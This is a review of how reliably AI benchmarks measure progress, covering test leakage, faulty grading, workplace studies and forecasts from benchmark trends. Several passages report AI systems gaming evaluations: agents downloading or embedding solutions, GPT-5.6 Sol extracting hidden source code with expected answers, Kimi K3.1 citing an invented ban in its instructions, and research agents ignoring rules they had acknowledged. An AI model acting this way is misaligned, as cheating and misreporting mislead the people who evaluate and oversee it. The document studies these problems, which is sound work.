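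Qin and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models have adapted to the familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may just be harder. An extra rule gives an agent one more way to fail, and a change to the starting code can make a repair more complicated. If the changes made the tasks harder by the same amount for every model, the two models would lose about the same in log-odds. They lost 0.63 and 0.89, and with so few tasks that difference could easily be chance, so the figures fit both explanations equally well.

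A good control would be a capable model whose training ended before DeepSWE became public. If its score also fell by around 15 points, the alterations would explain the drop. If it barely fell, familiarity would be the better explanation. Skilled programmers could also serve as a control by doing tasks from both versions, with each person seeing only one version of a given task.

The comparison also can't show how much of the gain from one generation to the next is specific to DeepSWE, because Qin's team didn't test either model's predecessor. Most of the difference between these two models remained on the altered tasks, where Kimi led by 5.5 points, compared with 8.0 on the originals.

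### Hidden rules in an agent's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of leaked tests than its score can. An agent on Terminal-Bench sees the task instruction but not the tests that grade its result. If its reasoning includes a rule that appears only in those tests, the model may have seen them in training.

Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported this behaviour in November 2026, in a report that was not peer reviewed. As Qin and colleagues describe the report, Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated hidden grading rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

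Qin's team repeated the study on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In one, the models solved the tasks normally. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list the instructions it had received. The table shows how many tasks produced at least one apparent hidden rule:

| Setting | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | 1 of 63 (1.6%) | 9 of 63 (14.3%) |
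| Listing its instructions | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 34 of 66 (51.5%) |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But a language model did the judging, and what looks like knowledge of a hidden rule can be a good guess. For example, on a task that asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so a well-informed model could come close without having seen the tests.

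A task about radioactivity in food is harder to explain this way. K3.1 Pro treated a correction as physically justified but then rejected it, citing a ban in its instructions. The instructions contained no such ban, and the resulting value fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. The older model's results give a rough idea of how often guesses and judging errors produce a match. The experiment with contradictory task files is the best evidence, because a model that was only guessing sensibly should have changed its answer.

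These results suggest that recall of test content increased between two successive generations, but they don't show how much recall raised the score. If K3.1 Pro passed all nine tasks only because of the rules it stated, recall would account for 14 points on those 63 tasks. But it may have passed some of the nine anyway, and it may have used other rules without stating them.

Agents can also obtain answers during the test. The Terminal-Bench team has listed several cases from its public leaderboards. One company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet and added them to its notes. Another company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and a third had uploaded the test files along with its software. The team now requires a full log of every successful attempt, and a language model checks the logs for such shortcuts. These gains come from the harness or internet access, so the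 same model would lose the advantage without them.

### Memory and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Leaks do more damage when a test also has faulty grading. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500) had tests that reject correct solutions.

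On such a problem, a model that works out a good repair for itself may fail, while one that remembers the original repair can pass because the tests were built around it. Once the leading models have solved most of the sound problems, further gains may depend increasingly on this kind of memory. However, OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed them, so faulty tests are probably less common among the other 362.

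### Two studies that found no clear effect

If leaks or practice accounted for much of the progress between generations, newer models should gain most on the most exposed tasks. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, tested this with 84 game-development tasks in Roblox Studio, the editor for the Roblox game platform. They had published 46 in October 2025 without solutions and the other 38 in April 2026 with solutions.

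For each model they calculated a gap:

gap = score on tasks with withheld solutions − score on tasks with public solutions

They then measured how the gap changed from the older model to the newer one in each of nine pairs, and averaged the changes within each model family. A negative change means the newer models gained more on the tasks with public solutions, as one would expect if those solutions had leaked into training.

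| Family | Average change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 |
| GPT | +2.9 |
| GLM | −1.6 |
| Gemini | −5.8 |

The mean is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0, so the study shows no clear sign that newer models benefited from public solutions. The interval is wide because it rests on only four families. By a rough calculation from their spread, the true effect would have to be about 8 points for a test like this to detect it 80% of the time. The Claude, GPT and GLM families each gained only about 6 points from their older to their newer model, so leaked solutions could have produced a gain that large on the exposed tasks and the study might still have missed it.

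The timing also weakens the test. Turkel and colleagues ran the models between May and July 2026, only weeks or months after the solutions appeared, so many of the models had probably finished most of their training before the solutions were public. The tasks without public solutions had been online for half a year longer, together with their prompts and checks. If both kinds of exposure helped newer models, the two effects would partly cancel out. If both generations had seen the same material, the gap would not change, however much the material helped.

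Ho and colleagues used the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for over-optimisation across the field. They divided recent benchmarks into nine that at least one major developer had reported results on and ten that none had. If companies trained specifically for the benchmarks they report, their models should look more capable on the first group than on the second.

The models looked slightly more capable on the reported tests, by 0.12 units. This equals two or three months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. On a test with a slope of 2, it would raise a score of 50% to about 56%. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they divided the benchmarks at random many times and recalculated it. The p-value, the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark fixed the scale,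 always above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Those p-values also show roughly how large a difference the study could have detected. If the random differences follow a bell curve, the study could reliably detect only a true difference of about 0.3 to 0.4 units or more, which is over half a year of progress. On the same test with a slope of 2, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 units would add 15 to 19 points to the score of a model at 50%. The study therefore makes very large and widespread over-optimisation less likely, but its results are consistent with a benefit of 5 or 10 points on the tests that developers report.

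Whether developers report a benchmark is also an imperfect sign of whether they train for it. A company can train a model for a test and leave that test out of its announcements, and training for one programming test may help with another that nobody reports. Since the 0.12 units are an average over many models, a single developer that trained heavily on test questions would hardly change the figure. The data also end in 2025, before the release of the ERNIE and Kimi models that reproduced test questions and hidden rules.

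## Test gains compared with results in real work

A benchmark gain can carry over to new questions of the same kind and still make little difference to someone using the model at work. A typical benchmark task has a clear request, all the necessary files and a fixed standard for the result. At work, people leave things out of their requests, the right file may be one of hundreds, and a colleague decides whether the result is good enough. Some benchmarks imitate paid work, but they did not form a separate factor in Zhu's leaderboard analysis, so a high score on them may reflect little beyond general ability.

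To compare test scores with results at work, some researchers add a workplace condition to a test and measure how far scores fall, while others measure what people and agents produce in real projects. Few of these studies compare successive model generations, so they are better evidence of the size of the gap than of whether it is shrinking.

### Finding the right files

People who write agentic tests usually choose the files for each task. To measure how much this helps agents, *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as auditing a supplier's change, with 72 marking criteria in total.

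Agents did each task in two settings. In one, they had everything that an employee in that job could see, which was 775 files for some jobs. In the other, they had only the files that one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine. The table shows the share of criteria they met:

| Model | All the employee's files | Expert's selection | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
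| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 6.3 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| All three | 68.0% | 76.7% | 8.7 | 0.44 |

The agents lost points mainly because they didn't find the evidence. They read the documents needed for a criterion in 90.4% of cases when given the expert's selection of files, but in only 72.8% when given all the files. Once they had read the evidence, they met the criterion about equally often in both settings (82.7% and 84.2%), so the extra files don't seem to have made them worse at using it.

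The strongest model did not clearly lose less than the others. Claude Opus 5 lost the fewest points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest of the three, lost almost as few and had the smallest loss in log-odds. Hua and Lian didn't test these models' predecessors, but if a new generation improved mainly at searching, a test with hand-picked files would miss much of the gain.

The 95% interval for the overall difference is wide, from 1.0 to 15.6 points, because the study has only eight tasks, all from one company. Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's score by 6.6 points on average, as much as many gains between model generations. On one task, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, perhaps because the experts had left out records that helped explain the evidence.

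### Requests in users' own words

Agents' performance dropped more when the request changed. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 web tasks from existing benchmarks, such as planning a trip or sending a job offer. A language model simulated 44 users, including domain experts, retired people and busy managers, and rewrote each task as four of them might have asked for it. The agent saw only the rewritten request, but it could ask the simulated user questions.

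The table lists the nine models in order of release, with the average share of each task's requirements that they met:

| Model | Original request | Users' requests | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 77% | 48% | 37% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Grok 4.6 | 68% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73% | 50% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 42% | 42% |
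| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70% | 44% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 47% | 31% |

Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score. Models that did better on the original requests lost more points, but their relative loss was about the same as that of weaker models. Newer models did not clearly lose a smaller share of their scores. The correlation between release order and relative loss is about −0.3, which could easily be chance with nine models. Each model comes from a different product line, so the comparison can't show whether any developer's new model handles such requests better than its old one.

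Li and colleagues traced the cause of each loss. In 59.9% of cases, the agent acted on what the user had asked for but got at least one requirement wrong, which looks like a limit of the model. In 17.1%, the user had never mentioned the missing requirements, so the user was partly responsible, though a better agent might have asked. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped early because the user had wanted a draft or a chance to review it, and the scoring program counted this as a failure even though the agent had followed instructions.

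When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Across all nine models, only 24% of the questions agents asked were about something the user had left out.

The users were simulated, so the size of the loss may differ with real people. Two human annotators agreed with the automatic judge 86% and 88% of the time on whether a requirement was met, but their satisfaction ratings exactly matched the simulated user's only about 37% of the time. The figures for completed requirements therefore seem more reliable than those for satisfaction.

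### Whether maintainers would accept a patch that passes

On SWE-bench Verified, a patch succeeds if it passes the tests, but the maintainers who decide which changes to merge into a software project also care about readability and the project's conventions. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

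The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

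This study compares generations, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). METR calls this weak evidence, partly because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that held the record when they were released.

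Even if maintainers accepted the same share of passing patches from every model, the acceptance rate would rise by fewer points than the test score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, and a line fitted to all five models' test scores rises by about 28 points a year. The adjusted acceptance rate averaged about 57% of the test score. If that ratio had stayed constant, the gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured. The results are therefore consistent with maintainers accepting the same share of passing patches from old and new models, or a somewhat higher share from new ones.

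Models can also improve in ways the automatic score doesn't measure. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but according to METR, Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.

The tests are sometimes too strict as well. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit had found a much higher rate, but only among problems that models often failed.

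The rejections don't show a fixed limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards.

### Agents given a research question

Some work, such as open-ended research, has no tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

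For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. They rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

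The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, unconvincing experiments. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

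The agents also stopped following instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents ignored rules on exploration time that they had acknowledged at the start. IFBench checks constraints within a single answer, so a high score may not predict whether an agent will still keep to a limit after several days of work.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, most of the failures recurred, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little of it for writing.

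Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at such research. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, which could have influenced the design. The study shows that research judgement and engineering ability can be far apart in the same model, but it can't show whether judgement improves more slowly, because the team did not run an older model under the same conditions.

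### Two years at a software company

Field studies can include everything that affects the use of a model, but this makes it hard to isolate the model's contribution. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

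The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues in the same months. In simplified form:

log(pull requests) = developer + month + β₁ × (uses AI) + β₂ × log(1 + earlier AI-written lines)

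The "developer" term removes lasting differences between people, and the "month" term removes changes that affected everyone. β₁ is the jump in output when someone starts using AI, and β₂ measures how output grows as they use it more. At the level of use in April 2026, their combined effect was 0.38, which multiplies output by e^0.38, or 1.46. He and colleagues use this as their main estimate.

Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive developers would build up more AI-written code anyway. Two methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started gave average gains of just 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. Those methods may underestimate a gain that grows with use. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry.

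Developers seem to have done more work, not just split the same work into smaller pull requests. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

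Anthropic released three models during the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each release, but AI use was rising steeply across the company at the same time. As a check, they added an invented release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the three Anthropic releases. They treated August as a month without a model launch, although OpenAI released GPT-5 then. The records also don't show which model each developer used. Two years of detailed data therefore weren't enough to separate the effect of better models from the effects of more practice and heavier use.

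### Review as a bottleneck

The company's reviewers also had more code to check. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger proportion of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

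Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how AI use affects code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. When reviews happen, they may take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first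 human review to merging.

A model that writes twice as much good code won't double what a company can safely release if reviewers can't keep up. The limit is then the company's review capacity, which a test of the model alone won't detect. A new model could still ease the problem if its code needed less checking, but pass rates don't measure that.

Other steps in delivering a product can also limit the benefit of a gain in coding. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, with no matching rise in downloads. Releases also depend on planning and testing, and downloads depend on demand, so the smaller increases don't necessarily mean the extra code was poor.

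### Novices in a biology laboratory

For knowledge, the most direct comparison with practical work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Of 153 novices in a biology laboratory, some could use language models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. Among those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

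These percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, if the groups were nearly equal in size. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better. The result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or almost tripling it. The trial therefore gives no sign of a large benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

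The trial also can't show whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge, because a novice could fail even with a model that could supply it, by asking the wrong question, accepting a wrong answer or making a mistake in the manual steps. It tested only mid-2025 models, so it can't show whether the gains in factual recall during 2026 would have helped. A new trial could test this by giving some novices the mid-2025 models and others a current one, with enough participants, or easy enough tasks, for more than a handful to finish.

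## Forecasts built on benchmark trends and how they have fared

Forecasters use the scores of existing models to estimate what later ones will achieve. Most extend the curve of a single test, forecast a general index and convert it into test scores, or extend the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. Each method relies on a measure that has risen in a roughly straight line continuing to do so.

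### Extending the curve of one test

Scores on a test usually follow an S-curve over time. They rise slowly while almost every task is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when few unsolved tasks remain. The simplest formula for such a curve assumes that the log-odds of the best score s rise by the same amount b every year:

ln[s / (1 − s)] = a + bt

Suppose the best model solves 5 of 100 agentic tasks one year and 10 the next. The log-odds of success have risen by 0.75, and two more years at that pace would bring the score to 33%. Chance could easily have made the counts 4 and 11 instead, and the forecast would then be 52%.

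Ho and colleagues point out that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Once they do, the test may soon saturate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* said in 2025 that nobody could forecast test scores for 2027 models, because tests hard enough for them didn't exist yet.

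Training aimed at one test distorts this method more than it does the others. If a developer starts training models on that type of task, the score jumps, and a forecaster who fits a line through the jump mistakes a one-off gain for a lasting rate of improvement.

### Forecasting an index and converting it into scores

A general index depends less on any one test. In an early version of this approach, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto condensed the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models into a few components. They found they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler, non-agentic tests.

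Epoch AI's index, the ECI, now serves the same purpose. The best score stood at 167 in September 2026 and had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. To turn an index value into a test score, a forecaster uses an S-curve with the index in place of time:

expected score = ceiling / (1 + e^(−slope × (index − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the index value at which a model gets half the highest attainable score. Epoch AI publishes such a fitted curve for each benchmark. Here is a forecast for two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.15 per index point. The agentic test has its midpoint at 165 and no faulty tasks, while the knowledge test has its midpoint at 140 and a ceiling of 92%.

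| Test | Now (index 167) | In a year, if the index rises 7 | In a year, if the index rises 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 57% | 79% | 92% |
| Knowledge | 90.4% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

If progress continues at its usual pace, the agentic score will be about 12 points higher after a year than if progress slows by half. That is three or four times the standard error of a single score on 100 tasks. On the knowledge test, the two cases differ by less than half a point. Even with 12,000 questions, the standard error would be about a quarter of a point. A small mistake in the estimated ceiling would also shift the forecast more than halving the pace of progress would.

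The agentic test is more informative because current models score near its midpoint, not because it involves tools. A closed-book factual test such as AA-Omniscience can also measure progress, since the best model still misses about a third of the questions. After another year at the usual pace, the expected score on the hypothetical agentic test would reach 99%, making it nearly useless too.

The forecast rests on three assumptions that can all fail: the index keeps rising steadily, the forecaster has the right curve, and the new model has no unusual strengths or weaknesses on this test. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. It also warns that developers can make their models look more capable overall by optimising for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models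 do this more. A forecast based on the inflated index would then overestimate those models' scores on tests their developers had not optimised for.

New tests cause the opposite error. Few models have done well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat, lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate how hard the tests are. If the estimated midpoint of the invented agentic test were 175 instead of the true 165, the forecast for next year would be 71% instead of 92%.

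### Time horizons

METR, which ran the study of maintainers' reviews, compares models of very different ability by task length because, unlike a test score, it has no maximum. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

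METR first times people on a large set of software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, gives as

probability of success = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the S-curve from the ECI formula, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and α determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the probability is 50%. Setting it to 80% gives

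80% horizon = h / 4^(1/α)

The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5 in August 2025. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which implies an α of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 87% of tasks a tenth as long. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can be trusted with every task under two hours.

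The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the period measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the full series, which starts in 2019, and at 89 days since 2024. These rates correspond to 3.6-fold and 17-fold growth in a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours. A year later, the longest horizon would be about 43 hours at the slower rate and 206 hours at the faster one, or roughly one working week and five.

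The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some times are estimated from a few attempts and others are guesses for tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

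An error of that kind moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. It would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by three and a half months at the 89-day rate, or nearly eight months at the slower one. The reanalysis couldn't rule out a different error that would change the slope. If the people who attempted METR's harder tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the easy ones, the harder tasks would look too short by comparison.

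### Converting the index into horizons

Ho and colleagues connected the index to METR's measurements. With C for a model's ability on their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, they found that

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted this line to about 60% of the models in METR's data. On the rest, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming tasks much like METR's, but it did worse than predicting the average horizon for every model, so similar tasks are evidently not enough to make a test a good predictor.

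At the time of the study, frontier ability was rising by 0.55 units a year, which implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. Extending this trend to October 2028 gave an ability of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. An error of just 0.1 in the ability estimate changes the horizon by about 45%. The 17-week figure is also hard to reproduce, because the published formula converts an ability of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks.

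### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it used until late 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and the set had almost none that the strongest models usually failed. Lee reports that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

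GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with its standard harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that its time horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating runs. The figures are more than four doublings apart, or over a year of progress even at the 89-day doubling time. METR didn't consider either figure a reliable measure of what the model could do.

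METR released a new version in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evidence from public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

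### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A forecaster has to decide how much of the past to use. Ho and colleagues used a program to find when the trend in ability changed most. The program identified April 2024, when the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. METR's data suggest a similar change that year. Reasoning models, which appeared that autumn, are an obvious possible cause of at least part of the change.

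Still, the program finds accelerations too easily. When Ho and colleagues ran it on invented data with perfectly steady progress, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes, which then need other evidence to confirm them.

*General capability* offers a different explanation for the agreement between the two measures. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onward, as developers began to train models for such work. The new tests also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times those of the older ones in the ECI's data. If the statistical method doesn't correctly account for this difference, steady progress can appear to speed up once the new tests dominate.

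The essay finds the same possible fault in METR's task set. The shortest tasks are single steps that take a person seconds, while most of the others are longer projects. Small gains per step compound over a long task, so the same progress raises scores faster on the projects. The trend in scores bends upward at about the point where models finish the short tasks and start to improve on the projects.

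Counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, an odd result that supports this account. METR's formula uses a single slope for tasks of all lengths. The failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them it is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

These are reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration, but they don't show that it wasn't real. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, doesn't show the acceleration, which fits the essay's explanation. But the tests that do show it are also the ones that would improve most if reasoning training really had sped up progress. Running a fixed set of older and newer tests, each with enough hard tasks, on models from before and after 2024 would help tell the explanations apart.

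There is evidence of a second acceleration at one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

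METR cautioned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, might overstate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A forecast for public models based on the steady 14 points a year could be too low if those models are released soon.

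### A scale without natural units

Terms like "faster" and "twice as much" only make sense if equal steps on a scale represent equal gains in ability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear in this sense, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability* argues that the data can't establish this. Other curves would fit the same scores about as well but space the models differently, so only the order of the models is reasonably secure.

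Time horizons seem to have the same problem, even though an hour is a real unit. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If hours measured ability directly, this single update would be a larger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, exponential growth in horizons would correspond to steady growth in ability, and the ECI's straight line and METR's exponential curve would describe the same progress.

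The objection is strong against claims about how much more capable one model is than another. It matters less for a forecast of a test score, because anyone can later check the score whatever the units of ability are. But the forecast still depends on the choice of scale. The horizon would reach 26 hours if each of the next two Opus updates added another 426 minutes, but 72 hours if each multiplied it by the same factor as the last update did. Constant-factor growth fits past data better, since horizons have followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years, but the trend may not continue.

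### Separate forecasts for separate abilities

A single index also can't show whether agentic ability is rising faster than knowledge. In August 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four abilities and added scores from groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Judging by the tests that define them, the four abilities cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and questions from older exams, but not instruction following.

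The main forecast extends the best models' progress over the last year and a half. On agentic work, models were just reaching the level of skilled non-specialists and would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they would match individual experts in spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. In scientific knowledge, they had already passed every human group, though this reflects how broadly they can recall facts more than how well they would do research. The forecast excludes the older exams because nobody had run most of them on recent models.

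These dates depend heavily on which solution the statistical model converges to. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the researchers had to add assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. For a model with few scores, part of the trend that the forecast extends comes from that assumption. Even with the added assumptions, only six of ten runs agreed. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed people lower on agentic work, so that models would soon pass every human group. They also put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles, whereas the main forecast puts them above.

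The runs gave similar estimates of the leading models' ability and differed mainly in their estimates of human performance, which for agentic work come from only a few measurements. Testing more people would therefore improve these forecasts more than collecting more scores for leading models.

### How the forecasts turned out

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested several forecasting methods on past data before making predictions. Their final method used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's preferences between answers, and then used that rating to predict its scores on three agentic benchmarks. They predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents with little special preparation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

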